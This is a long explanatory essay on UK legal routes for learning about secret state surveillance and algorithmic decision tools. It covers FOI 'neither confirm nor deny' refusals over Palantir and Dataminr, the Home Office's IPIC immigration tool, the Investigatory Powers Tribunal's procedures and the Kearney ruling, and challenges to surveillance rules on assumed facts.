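The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives public bodies two duties when someone asks for information. They must confirm or deny that they hold it, and they must release it if they do. Each duty has its own exemptions, and a "neither confirm nor deny" (NCND) answer is a refusal of the first. Police forces usually rely on section 24(2), which applies when silence is required to safeguard national security, and section 31(3), which applies when an answer would be likely to prejudice law enforcement. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) interprets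 "required" as "reasonably necessary", which means silence must be more than useful but need not be essential.

A requester can complain to the Commissioner, who first decides whether the exemption applies to the facts (is "engaged", in legal terms). The Commissioner weighs the public interest in an answer only if the exemption applies. The exemption for security bodies that blocked the request about Apple's notice does not require this weighing.

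The requester can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can substitute its own decision for the Commissioner's, a fuller review than courts normally give to NCND. If a minister has signed a certificate that national security requires the refusal, the Tribunal considers only whether the minister had reasonable grounds. Appeals can succeed. Solicitors Journal's *Chaplin v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 ruling that the Cabinet Office had wrongly refused to say whether it held some kinds of information about a damehood for a former head of the Metropolitan Police. Appeals can also take years. In one First-tier Tribunal case about a Home Office NCND, the requester complained to the Commissioner in December 2023, and a judge was still setting directions in September 2025, partly because of a dispute over the format of the hearing.

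### Thirty-five silent police forces

Palantir is an American company whose software connects an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. In November 2022 the journalist Max Colbert asked British police forces whether they had bought or tried its products in the past five years. The forces consulted a central unit at the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing nationally. In emails that Police Scotland later released, NPCC (2024) told any force that had already acknowledged using Palantir to confirm what was public and to neither confirm nor deny covert uses. It told all other forces to neither confirm nor deny anything.

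The unit's two main reasons were that hackers could use a program's name to attack police systems, and that criminals who sent the same question to every force could "map" which ones had a tool. Colbert objected that the software was a closed system inside police computers, so knowing its name would not help anyone get round it. He also pointed out that other public bodies used Palantir openly. The unit stood by its advice but conceded that the software was "not necessarily for covert use". Its policy covered all software, overt or covert, unless the police had acknowledged it nationally, as they had with Microsoft's products.

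Leicestershire Police then inadvertently disclosed a contract with Palantir through an award notice on a government website. The notice, *NECTAR* (2024), recorded a one-year contract worth £819,000 for an intelligence and investigation platform. That November, a requester cited the notice as proof that the exemptions could not apply. The NPCC unit reviewed its position and kept it.

The campaign group Good Law Project asked all 45 UK police forces about Palantir, and Colbert (2025), in *UK police forces dodge questions on Palantir*, reported that 35 refused to answer. Leicestershire had removed its contract details from the public record. Northamptonshire argued that published information may later disappear, whereas a freedom-of-information response stays public indefinitely. By that reasoning, a force can delete its own published notice and then refuse to release the information it contained.

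Not every police force refused to answer. Gwent Police said it knew of no Palantir contract, and the forces in Scotland, South Wales and South Yorkshire said they had found none. As with the border agency's letters, each denial made it more likely that a refusal elsewhere meant "yes". Colbert noted that Bedfordshire Police had told the Times that Palantir's software gave Britain its first AI-policed county.

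Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complained to the Commissioner about the central unit in June 2025. According to Democracy for Sale's *Uncovered*, the ICO replied that public bodies may seek central advice, provided they still meet their deadlines and ignore who is asking. There is a case for central advice because NCND fails when forces answer differently. But central advice can also turn one mistaken view of the law into dozens of identical refusals.

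On 4 September 2025 the Commissioner rejected that view. In ICO's *Chief Constable Surrey Police* (2025) and ICO's *Chief Constable Cambridgeshire Constabulary* (2025), the Commissioner found that neither exemption was engaged and that each force had to confirm or deny whether it held the requested information. The ICO reached the same result that day in its decisions on Hertfordshire and Nottinghamshire. Because the exemptions were not engaged, the Commissioner did not weigh the public interest.

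An order to confirm or deny does not oblige a force to hand over documents, however. If it holds any, it can still refuse to release them for a different reason, and requesters then start again:

- Merseyside Police held a draft impact assessment for a Palantir proposal that it never took forward. In ICO's *Chief Constable Merseyside Police* (2025), the Commissioner decided that the wording of the request did not cover that document.
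- Leicestershire Police could withhold most of its Palantir information on law enforcement and commercial grounds. ICO's *Chief Constable Leicestershire Police* (2026), dated 5 January, nevertheless required it to release most of the contract.
- Leicestershire then refused a request for a redacted copy of that contract as vexatious. The ICO rejected this on 14 April 2026 and ordered disclosure again. The same day the ICO rejected the same excuse for correspondence about two Palantir systems, and found that the force had also missed the deadline for replying.

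Journalists got further by combining sources. Colbert and Chowdhury (2026), in *Palantir*, counted six forces that had processed data with the company's software, at a cost of £7.8 million since 2023. Lancashire Police, which had at first refused to answer, disclosed a contract worth £860,420. Cambridgeshire, one of the forces under the September order, told the reporters that it was aware of pilot work in partner forces. It admitted to a two-month pilot of its own only after they found an £11,998 payment to Palantir in its spending records.

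Some police forces now answer when asked whether they have worked with Palantir. In *Palantir* (2026), Avon and Somerset Police told a requester that it had never had a contract or trial with the company. The requester had quoted a national police covenant that promises "Maximum Transparency by Default" for AI. The covenant did not change the central unit's advice in 2024, and many forces were still refusing to confirm any work with Palantir in August 2026.

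### Why Dataminr stayed secret

Dataminr is an AI platform that scans publicly available data for early signs of emergencies and other major events. ICO's *National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC)* (2026), issued two days after the January decision on Leicestershire, allowed the council to refuse to confirm or deny whether it held information about Dataminr. The council had cited the same two exemptions as the forces in the Palantir cases, and this time section 24(2), on national security, was enough to justify the refusal. ICO's *South Yorkshire Police* (2022) had already upheld a similar refusal.

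The most likely explanation is how criminals could use the answer. The Metropolitan Police had given the other forces wording for refusing questions about Palantir. In its example, criminals who learned that a tool does not search a particular social media site would move to that site. The example suits Dataminr much better than Palantir. Someone who knows that the police monitor public data with a named product can study the product and change what they post, but there is no equally obvious way to respond to learning that Surrey Police has joined up its own databases.

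Publicity probably mattered too. By September 2025, Bedfordshire had boasted about Palantir in a national newspaper and Leicestershire had published a price, so it would have added little if another force had confirmed using it. The mapping argument cannot explain the Dataminr result, because that request went to one national body, whose answer could not have shown which parts of the country had the tool.

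If this explanation is right, people will find it easier to learn about software that organises records than about software that looks for suspects. But they need to know about both, since either kind can put someone wrongly under suspicion. The risk model that flagged Nadia would probably be treated like Dataminr unless ministers had already talked about it.

### The Home Office's immigration tool

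A Home Office system called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. The Home Office released material about how it works only after the campaign group Privacy International had spent a year on freedom-of-information requests and complained to the Commissioner. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials that refer to recommendations on removals, bail conditions and cases under the scheme that lets EU citizens stay after Brexit. The Home Office still refused to say which decisions the tool makes recommendations about.

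IPIC uses records of a person's detention, health and vulnerabilities, and location data from the GPS tags that some people on immigration bail must wear. The Home Office has previously listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An error like that could feed into a recommendation, just as the recycled phone number fed into Nadia's score. Privacy International found that the Home Office does not tell migrants that the algorithm exists, so someone facing removal may spend their appeal arguing about the law when the real problem is an error in their record.

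Officials have to accept or reject each recommendation, so a human is formally involved. Privacy International argues that the design pushes them towards accepting. Officials must explain a rejection in writing but not an acceptance, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. This is good evidence of pressure to accept, but the documents don't show how often officials reject recommendations, so they don't establish whether the pressure changes decisions or whether the review is real.

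The Home Office also cites human review when asked about other tools. In October 2026 a spokesperson defended two programs that summarise asylum interviews and search policy documents, saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools cannot be used in isolation. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports this statement, and also that the borders inspectorate had asked campaigners for more information while choosing its topics for the next year.

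*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a six-month investigation of those two programs by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, found that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July, and that asylum seekers were still not told when AI had summarised their case. The 0.3 per cent figure refers to quality audits, so it doesn't prove that caseworkers failed to read the original interviews. But if a caseworker did rely on a faulty summary, the applicant would have no reason to ask about it.

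On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Commissioner about IPIC and a second tool used to review electronic tagging. Its *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* sets out eight grounds, including that the Home Office gives people inconsistent information, that it lacks a clear legal basis for the processing, and that human involvement may sometimes be so slight that the software in effect decides alone. If the Commissioner accepted the last of these, the Home Office would have to meet the stricter duties that apply to fully automated decisions, including the duty to tell people. The group's account of the complaint mentions no ruling.

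### Whether disclosure would let people cheat

The Home Office refuses to list IPIC's recommendations, arguing that migrants would "game" the system by submitting false information to get favourable decisions. Privacy International calls this argument illogical, because a list of the decisions a tool advises on doesn't explain how the tool reaches its advice.

The campaigners have the better argument on this narrow point. To cheat a model, a person must know which facts change its output and be able to alter those facts. Telling people that IPIC advises on bail conditions doesn't give them that knowledge or ability. Much of IPIC's data also comes from the Home Office's own records, such as detention history and tag readings, which migrants can't easily falsify.

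The argument is stronger against releasing the rules themselves. Applicants supply some of the facts about their health, for instance, and if a manual showed which answers moved a case down the queue, some would give those answers. Officials could add that small disclosures add up, so a harmless list might become useful to someone who also had the manual.

Freedom-of-information law is poorly suited to this because anything released to one person is released to everyone. An individual notice could be much narrower. The Home Office could tell a man that IPIC had recommended his removal, and show him the personal details it had used, without publishing any rule. If the photograph was of somebody else, he could then point that out. A smuggler comparing many such notices might still work out some of the rules, the same danger the twenty couriers pose to the border agency, but most immigration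 cases have nothing to do with smuggling.

### National security as a general answer

The Open Rights Group published a broader survey, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), on 27 October 2026. *Automated Discrimination* uses interviews and Home Office documents to list the AI tools that the immigration system uses or is trying out. They include programs that estimate asylum seekers' ages, sift through the phones of people who arrive irregularly, and flag possible sham marriages with a red or green light. Chiusi found that officials routinely cite national security to refuse requests or black out documents, and that in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings.

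The group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, calls this "near total secrecy". That phrase is too strong, because many of the group's findings rely on documents the Home Office released. The evidence does support the narrower complaint that national security, though a plausible reason to hide how drones watch the Channel, is a much less obvious reason to hide how software sorts marriage applications. Chiusi recommends a narrower legal definition of national security and a robust public register of government AI tools.

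Open Rights Group's *New report* quotes Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP, who said that an asylum seeker who suspects an AI mistake must be able to know that officials used the technology. A public register would only partly meet that need. If it listed the Home Office's AI tool for summarising interviews, each applicant could infer that officials had used it in their case, because the group found that they use it in every asylum decision. But IPIC recommends some people and not others, so a migrant could not tell from a register entry whether it had recommended them.

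### Lawsuits and leaks

A court case can force the disclosure of documents about one person, which a freedom-of-information request cannot. In England, a public body facing judicial review, the procedure for testing whether official action was lawful, must explain its decision candidly to the court. But the claimant first needs enough evidence to persuade a judge that the case is arguable, and someone who does not know that software was used has none. Even then, public interest immunity may keep the crucial document out of the case.

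A strong claim may also end before any disclosure. In 2020, after campaigners threatened litigation, the Home Office agreed to withdraw an algorithm that sorted visa applications and treated some nationalities differently. Later applicants no longer faced the tool, but there was no judgment from which earlier applicants could learn whether it had affected them.

Leaks have exposed more internal doubts about these systems than official releases have. Good Law Project obtained the data protection assessment for a Palantir contract that the Metropolitan Police uses to monitor its own officers. The assessment showed that the force was processing data on officers' health, political opinions and sex lives before it had finished its ethical review. Computer Weekly saw internal Bedfordshire memos recording a "medium risk" that the police would use data in disproportionate or unnecessary ways.

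A leak is not official confirmation, as the Apple case showed, so an agency may still refuse to discuss a document that is already public. Officials who leak documents to reporters risk their jobs and sometimes prosecution, so few will do it unless they already think something is wrong. The public is therefore least likely to hear about a system whose faults its own staff have not noticed.

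## The Investigatory Powers Tribunal

People can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (IPT) about what they suspect without evidence such as a contract record, a leak or an admission. Judges then look in the agency's files on their behalf, but most complainants never learn what the judges found.

The arrangement grew out of the case of James Malone, an antiques dealer who discovered by chance in 1977 that the police were listening to his calls. He sued and lost, because no English law made tapping unlawful, but in 1984 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour. Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*, a history by Keenan, reports that Home Office officials had already begun planning a panel of advisers who would not tell people whether the police had tapped their phones, but could assure them that any tap had a good reason. Parliament created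 such a body in 1985. It never sat in public and never upheld a complaint. The IPT replaced it in October 2000 under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, the same day the Human Rights Act came into force.

### Bringing a complaint

Anyone can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (IPT), free of charge, that a public body has unlawfully used covert techniques against them. The tribunal also hears complaints about the conduct of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and it is the only place to bring human rights claims against those agencies. In a November 2025 lecture published by the tribunal, Lord Justice Singh, who had just finished seven years as its president, said that complainants often need only set out what happened to the best of their knowledge or belief. Because the techniques are covert, complainants can hardly do more than this.

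The European Court examined this procedure in *Kennedy v United Kingdom* (2010). Malcolm Kennedy, who ran a removals business after serving a prison sentence, suspected that the police were intercepting his calls because some callers could not get through and he was receiving hoax calls. The IPT considered his complaint and made no determination in his favour. The court held that the procedure had not denied him a fair trial. *Powers and Safeguards*, a chapter of an official review of surveillance law, quotes the court as emphasising how widely the tribunal was open to complainants and "the absence of any evidential burden".

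The tribunal raised the threshold slightly in *Human Rights Watch v Foreign Secretary* (2016). In 2015 it had ruled that the arrangements under which GCHQ received data from the American National Security Agency were unlawful until December 2014, because the public knew too little about the rules. Privacy International then encouraged people to ask whether this had affected them, and about 650 did. According to Burton in *Human Rights Watch & Ors v SoS for the Foreign & Commonwealth*, the agencies called the campaign a deliberate attempt to find out whom they held information on, and warned that real targets who learned the answer would change their behaviour.

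The tribunal refused to investigate all 650 claims automatically. ITPro's *Tribunal will not automatically listen to unlawful spying claims* reported that claimants would first have to provide more evidence. They did not have to prove surveillance, but they needed some reason, based on their own circumstances, to think they might be at risk of it. The judges also turned away claimants who lived abroad, until the European Court ruled against this in 2023.

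Nadia would meet this test more easily than most of the 650. A complaint that the state watches everybody would probably fail, but the tribunal could check a list of the dates when officers stopped her. She would normally have to complain within a year, although the judges can extend the limit.

### What the judges can see

Section 68(6) of the 2000 Act obliges the agencies to give the tribunal whatever documents and information it requires. An official signs a certificate that the agency has made all appropriate searches and knows of nothing else relevant.

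If the judges want to check what they have been told, they can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to do it. Singh described a case that the Commissioner had made public, in which a police force told the tribunal that it held nothing relevant. Inspectors then visited its offices, interviewed staff and went through its records. Inspectors can arrive without warning, so that nobody has time to prepare. The Commissioner also has a panel of technical advisers, which gives the judges indirect access to scientific expertise.

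Complainants see little or none of this material. To make up for their absence from secret hearings, the tribunal can appoint a lawyer known as counsel to the tribunal. Counsel proposes which documents the agency could release or summarise, cross-examines its witnesses in secret, and makes sure that the judges hear the relevant arguments. Counsel must also point out any arguable legal mistake in a decision the judges reach after a hearing that excluded the complainant. However, counsel assists the judges and does not act for the complainant as a special advocate would.

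Rule 7 of the tribunal's rules restricts what it can pass on, on grounds that include national security, serious crime, the country's economic well-being and the continued work of the agencies. Without an agency's consent, the tribunal normally may not disclose a document the agency supplied, or even that it supplied one. Keenan notes that the judges can prevent the government from relying on what it withholds. This helps the complainant when an agency needs the document for its defence, but not when the document supports the complainant's case.

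### "No determination in your favour"

Once the tribunal has decided a case, section 68(4) of the Act limits it to telling complainants either that it has made a determination in their favour or that it has made no determination in their favour. According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes*, the second answer means either that no relevant body did anything to the complainant that falls within the tribunal's powers, or that there was "some official activity" and it was lawful.

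Suppose 100 people complain to the Tribunal. The agencies have never taken an interest in 90 of them, have lawfully watched eight and have unlawfully watched two. The two receive a determination in their favour, and the other 98 receive identical letters, so the eight cannot tell that they are targets. The two find out that they were watched. The agencies objected to this risk in 2016, but the system allows it because a court that could never announce a breach would give nobody a remedy.

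Christopher Moore, a BBC journalist in Northern Ireland, received the second answer in July 2026, with two sentences of published reasoning. The public bodies had disclosed nothing about him openly, so the judges considered his claim entirely in secret.

This process can leave a mistake uncorrected, because the tribunal decides only whether officials acted lawfully. If an agency had reasonable grounds to suspect someone but was wrong, the surveillance may still have been lawful, and the complainant gets the same letter as any other unsuccessful complainant.

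It is difficult to challenge the tribunal's answer without knowing the reasons for it. Complainants have been able to appeal on points of law since the end of 2018, but by November 2025 Singh knew of only one case that had reached the Court of Appeal in England, and that appeal failed. Where no appeal is available, the High Court can review the tribunal's decisions. In late 2026 it refused permission for such a challenge in a case involving the Financial Conduct Authority (Crane, 2026, *Jonathan Worboys and Josephine Gillingwater represent the FCA*).

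### How often complainants win

The tribunal received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001, about 250 in 2015 and more than 400 in 2023. The total passed 800 in 2024, but over 400 of those cases came from the Manchester Arena bombing. Singh expected about 450 in 2025. Roughly a third of complaints concern the intelligence agencies, a third the police and other law enforcement bodies, and a third councils and other public authorities.

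Singh described the number of successful complaints as "relatively small but nevertheless significant" but gave no count. The tribunal dismisses the vast majority of complaints as frivolous or vexatious. "Frivolous" here includes complaints with no real foundation, even if they are made sincerely.

In its first nine years, the tribunal found for complainants only four times. The Register (2016) reported that the tribunal had upheld no complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until complainants could support their cases with documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013.

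A low success rate does not by itself show that the tribunal is timid. Some people wrongly believe that spies are following them, and the tribunal gives the same answer when surveillance was lawful as when there was none. The Snowden cases also depended partly on whether the rules themselves were lawful, a question that individual complainants had little chance of raising while the programmes were secret. Still, the tribunal found more when complainants brought outside information, which suggests that not having to prove anything helps them less than it might seem.

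### Kearney's £20,000

Vincent Kearney, the former BBC correspondent in the dispute over MI5's silence, also depended on outside information. Two other journalists, Barry McCaffrey and Trevor Birney, had complained that police spied on them after they made a documentary about the murder of six Catholics at Loughinisland in 1994. Disclosure in their case revealed that public bodies had obtained Kearney's phone data too. He and the BBC filed their claims in May 2024, almost 18 years after some of the events, and no agency had told him before then.

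On 23 July 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) set out what had happened:

- MI5's applications in 2006 did not mention that Kearney was a journalist. Its 2009 application did, and stated that the aim was to identify a source, but nobody weighed this against the protection that the law gives to journalists' sources.
- The Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) applied for data in 2009, 2013 and 2014. One of the 2013 authorisations seemed to treat Kearney as a suspect in a corruption inquiry, which he was not.
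- The Metropolitan Police, working for the PSNI, obtained more than three months of his phone records, including location data. It did so after a BBC programme questioned the independence of Northern Ireland's police ombudsman.
- Durham police officers, also acting for the PSNI, later reused the Metropolitan Police's data in another leak inquiry.

The agencies had conceded that they broke the law, but not that the surveillance was disproportionate. MI5 complained in the secret hearing that counsel to the tribunal had never raised this point, though Kearney's lawyers had raised it some weeks earlier. The judges answered that the state must justify interfering with someone's rights even if nobody prompts it to. They refused MI5's late request for time to find evidence and ruled that every interference was disproportionate.

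This review is much more demanding than the deferential one the tribunal applies to NCND. In a human rights claim, the tribunal decides for itself whether the surveillance was justified, and an agency with poor records may lose a case it could have won. After gunmen murdered a police constable, Stephen Carroll, in March 2009, Kearney took a call claiming responsibility, and the PSNI sought his phone data. The judges thought the PSNI could quite possibly have justified this properly, but it lost because its documents did not contain a proper justification.

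The tribunal ordered MI5 and the PSNI to pay Kearney £10,000 each. It used as a guide a European Court award of €4,500 to a Ukrainian journalist, adjusted for inflation and the cost of living. It rejected a comparison with the £72,500 to £260,250 that English courts awarded to victims of newspaper phone hacking, because those awards were for a different kind of legal wrong. The 36 Group's *Tribunal rules MI5 and PSNI unlawfully accessed Journalist's Communications Data* (2026) describes the ruling as apparently the first to make the British security services pay damages to a journalist.

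Kearney still does not know everything. The judges made no determination in his favour against GCHQ and three government departments, or in favour of other people the BBC had named in a confidential list.

### Strasbourg's approval and MI5's evidence

The European Court has twice approved the tribunal's procedure. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), its Grand Chamber found that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated human rights, partly because no independent body authorised the warrants. But it praised the IPT as a robust remedy for anyone who suspected that the agencies had intercepted their messages. It reasoned that a court people can approach without being told they were under surveillance may protect them better than a system that relies on notifying them, because notification has so many exceptions.

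This approval assumes that the agencies tell the tribunal the truth, and in Beth's case they did not. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, found that MI5's false evidence had misled the High Court, the tribunal, the special advocates and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The tribunal relies on the Commissioner to check what agencies tell it, but the Commissioner had received the same false information.

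The Commissioner's office, IPCO, then investigated at the request of the High Court and the tribunal, and its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises the findings. The officer who had told a journalist about the informer X knew throughout that he had done so, as did others in MI5. MI5 twice assured the Commissioner's inspectors that it had neither confirmed nor denied anything. MI5 officers failed to meet their statutory duties of disclosure, and MI5's lawyers had not explained those duties to the people who supplied the evidence.

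MI5 apologised to Beth and paid her compensation in 2026 (ABC News, *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*). No court has punished anyone for the false evidence. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its head or any officer would not be in the public interest, but it left the police free to pass evidence of a crime to prosecutors (Reuters, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026).

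In *Spies and judges*, Green finds much of the court's reasoning unconvincing. The judges worried that a fine would take money from the fight against terrorism, yet courts often fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. The judges also thought they were badly placed to test the evidence, although courts do this routinely. Green accepts one of their reasons, that a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's findings. But MI5 disputes some of these findings, and nobody else seems likely to test them.

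One cause of the problem has a practical remedy. Carr and colleagues told agencies to call the person with the most direct knowledge as a witness, or else to name the people whose information the witness is passing on. Doing so might have exposed the gap in Witness A's evidence. But the court's guidance does not automatically bind the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which in December 2025 left open whether to follow it, pending later argument.

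The tribunal also cannot order one side to pay the other's legal costs. In the McCaffrey and Birney case, the PSNI disclosed evidence at 11.19 pm the night before a hearing, which the judges then had to abandon. Computer Weekly's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal has no power to award costs against PSNI* reported the ruling that followed in April 2025, in which five judges held that they could not make the force pay for the wasted work. They saw the case for such a power but left it to the Home Secretary or Parliament to create one. The rule protects a complainant from having to pay an agency's costs, but it also means that an agency loses little by delaying, even when a complainant with lawyers has to pay for an abandoned hearing.

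### American law asks for proof first

Singh knew of no other democracy with a court quite like the IPT. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which dates from 1978, mainly considers government requests to conduct surveillance. It does not hear complaints from people who suspect they are targets. They must sue in an ordinary court and first show that the surveillance has harmed them or is about to.

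The leading case is *Clapper v Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a 2008 law that let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad. They argued that the government was reasonably likely to intercept their calls to clients and sources. The Supreme Court rejected the case by five votes to four. It ruled that a reasonable likelihood was not enough because the harm had to be "certainly impending", and that the claimants could only speculate about whom the government would target.

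The claimants' side suggested instead that the government tell the judge privately whether it had targeted them. The majority objected that a terrorist could then sue to find out whether he was a target, because the judge's decision to continue or dismiss the case would reveal the answer. The IPT avoids this problem because it can investigate a complaint and then send the same fixed letter to someone who was lawfully watched as to someone who was never watched.

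An American claimant with better evidence may still lose. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, persuaded an appeals court in 2017 that it had plausibly alleged NSA surveillance of its traffic. The same court ended the case in 2021 because the government could not have defended itself properly without revealing state secrets, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

The US has a closer equivalent for some foreigners, the Data Protection Review Court. President Biden created it in October 2022, after the EU's highest court struck down an earlier agreement on sending personal data to America. People in the EU, the UK and a few other countries can complain through their national data regulator without showing that the US collected their data. An intelligence official investigates first. The complainant can then ask three judges to review the result, and a special advocate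 argues the complainant's side.

At both stages, the complainant receives a standard statement that, without confirming or denying any surveillance, the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy. If the 100 complainants in the earlier example went to this court, all would get the same reply, including the two whose rights the agency had violated. The court can correct errors, for example by ordering officials to delete unlawfully collected data, but it cannot tell the victims that they were right, and they cannot use its finding to claim compensation.

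The court's legal basis is also weaker than the IPT's, because it rests on an executive order and a regulation that a later administration can change without Congress. In January 2025 President Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent watchdog whose tasks include reviewing this complaints process. The EU's General Court nevertheless ruled that September that the Data Protection Review Court was sufficiently independent. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the challenge, appealed to the EU's highest court.

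### Which AI systems the tribunal could examine

The IPT's jurisdiction depends on who acted and by what method, not on how seriously a decision affects someone, so most government AI falls outside it.

| Use of AI | Can the IPT hear a complaint? | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MI5, MI6 or GCHQ uses a model to choose whom to investigate | Yes | None for a human rights claim |
| Police use a model on phone records obtained under surveillance powers | Yes for obtaining the records, arguably for the analysis | Data protection complaint or court claim |
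| Police secretly follow one person using facial recognition or social media monitoring | Usually, if it amounts to covert surveillance | Court claim |
| Police software links or scores a force's own records | Usually not | Data protection complaint or judicial review |
| Police openly scan faces in a street | No | Judicial review |
| Software recommends immigration enforcement or sorts visa applications | No | Immigration appeal, where one exists, or judicial review |
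| A model picks out benefit claims for investigation | No, unless covert surveillance follows | Benefits appeal or judicial review |

The second row is uncertain because the tribunal has not ruled on a model of this kind. In Kearney, the judges treated Durham's retention and use of Kearney's data as a separate interference with his rights, which needed its own justification even though another force had collected the data. An official who runs old phone records through a new model is also using them again, so a complainant could cite Kearney and ask who justified that use.

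Nadia does not know which row applies to her. Officers at the airport work for the border agency, and its model uses ordinary booking records, so the tribunal would probably have no jurisdiction over her score. But the suspicion came from a phone number that once belonged to a man under investigation. If MI5 had supplied that number to the agency, she could complain about MI5. She could not find out whether it did from the tribunal's fixed answer, which also covers cases where no relevant body did anything the tribunal has the power to consider.

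Suppose that MI5 did supply the number and the tribunal takes her case. The judges would first need records of the score, the data behind it, the version of the model and what the official did with the result. Section 68(6) entitles them to any of these records that MI5 has kept, but MI5 deletes some phone data automatically, as Kearney found. The judges would also need to test the model, which requires results for other travellers and someone able to interpret them. The Commissioner's technical advisers could help, but counsel to the tribunal would also need an expert to challenge MI5's account on her behalf. The company that sold the model may never have given MI5 some of the evidence, such as the training data, in which case MI5 could not hand it over.

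Nadia would be in a stronger position on the legal question than Kearney's opponents were. Once the tribunal finds that MI5 interfered with her private life, MI5 must justify it. If nobody recorded why a match with a phone number was enough, or checked how old the match was, that would count against MI5, as it did against the PSNI.

The judges could also solve Nadia's problem without telling her what it was. They have the power to ask complainants for information, so they could ask her to list her addresses, employers and phone numbers for the past five years, with dates. She would not learn from the question which item mattered, but her answer would show that she got the number after the investigation into its previous owner. MI5 might then correct its records, and the border agency might remove the mark. But if the judges decided that using the number had been lawful given what MI5 knew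 at the time, Nadia would receive the same letter as Moore.

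## Challenging the rules when the facts stay secret

Christopher Moore learned nothing about himself because the IPT considered his case entirely in secret. The IPT can hear a case largely in public when the claimant asks whether the law lets an agency do a certain kind of thing to anyone, rather than what the agency did to one person. The judges treat the claimant's allegations, which lawyers call assumed facts, as true for the sake of argument and rule on whether the conduct would be lawful.

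### How the hearing works

The IPT used this method for complaints that followed Edward Snowden's leaks. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other human rights groups challenged two programmes. Under Prism, the NSA collected messages from American internet companies, and GCHQ received some of them. Under Tempora, according to the leaked documents, GCHQ copied traffic from internet cables. The government admitted receiving Prism material, but it would neither confirm nor deny that Tempora existed, and it would not say whether it held the claimants' messages.

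The judgment by Burton (2014), in *Liberty v The Government Communications Headquarters & Others*, sets out the procedure:

1. The parties agreed on a short list of allegations and a list of legal questions. For Prism, they assumed that the agencies "might in principle" have obtained, kept and used the claimants' messages.
2. Their lawyers argued the legal questions in public for five days in July 2014.
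3. The judges held a one-day closed hearing, without the claimants, on the agencies' internal rules, which the government's barrister called "below the waterline". Counsel to the tribunal made the case for disclosure.
4. The agencies agreed to release a summary of some of the rules, and both sides made further submissions.
5. The judges ruled on the law in December 2014. They turned to what the agencies had done to each claimant only afterwards.

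The claimants did not even have to show an arguable case, which the High Court would have required, and the government could keep to its policy of neither confirming nor denying (NCND). A case can end before the last step, in which the judges examine the files.

### The legal test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Since James Malone's phone-tapping case in 1984, the European Court of Human Rights has held that the state needs both a legal power and rules of adequate quality. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, an English ruling on facial recognition, Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarise the requirements. The rules must be accessible, meaning that the public can find and understand them, and foreseeable, meaning that people can tell in broad terms how officials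 will use the power. A rule fails if it gives officials so much discretion that they, rather than the law, set the limits of the power.

The European Court said in Malone's case that foreseeability requires the law to give people an adequate indication of the circumstances in which the police may listen to their calls, but people need not be able to predict when the police will do so. Romania failed this test in 2000 because its law on secret intelligence files did not specify what information officials could record, about whom, or for how long they could keep it. Britain failed it in 2010 over a power to stop and search people without suspicion, which officers could use on a "hunch".

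This test is separate from proportionality, which concerns whether a particular intrusion is justified. If the rules are too vague, every interference with private life under them is unlawful, even if there was a good reason for it. A claimant can still argue that an intrusion was disproportionate when the rules pass the test.

Judges can therefore apply the test without knowing whether a system flagged Nadia, the traveller with the recycled phone number, or anyone else. They need to know that the power exists, what the rules say and what kind of intrusion the rules permit. The European Court also accepts claims from people who cannot show that officials used a secret power against them.

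More intrusive powers require more precise rules, but judges relax this test for national security. In 2014 the IPT held that the agencies could keep the details of their rules on sharing intelligence secret. It was enough that an independent body supervised the use of the rules, and that the public knew they existed and had an adequate indication of their content, which the judges called "signposting".

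### How publication made GCHQ's conduct lawful

Panopticon's *Above and below the waterline* (2014) reported that the tribunal found both programmes lawful. But the agencies released some of their rules on Prism only during the case. For example, they disclosed that, outside exceptional circumstances, they could ask a foreign government for unanalysed intercepted messages only if a British warrant already covered them. They also disclosed that they handled such messages under the same internal rules as messages they intercepted themselves.

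On 6 February 2015 the tribunal declared that the regime for receiving the American material had contravened the Convention before the disclosures but "now complies" (declaration reproduced in ObiterJ, 2015). New Law Journal (2015) reported that this was the tribunal's first finding against the intelligence agencies in 15 years.

GCHQ did not have to change what it did with the messages. Its conduct was unlawful in November 2014 but became lawful by the new year because the public could now read a summary of the existing rules. An agency that expects this result has little reason to publish its rules before someone sues. In 2016, the tribunal similarly held that the agencies' collection of bulk data had been unlawful until the government admitted to it.

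The claimants still gained something. A parliamentary committee and the commissioner who oversaw interception had already looked into Prism, asked whether GCHQ was using the Americans to get round British law, and cleared it. Only a case argued by opposing lawyers established that the public knew too little about the rules. Future claimants could also hold the agencies to the rules that were published.

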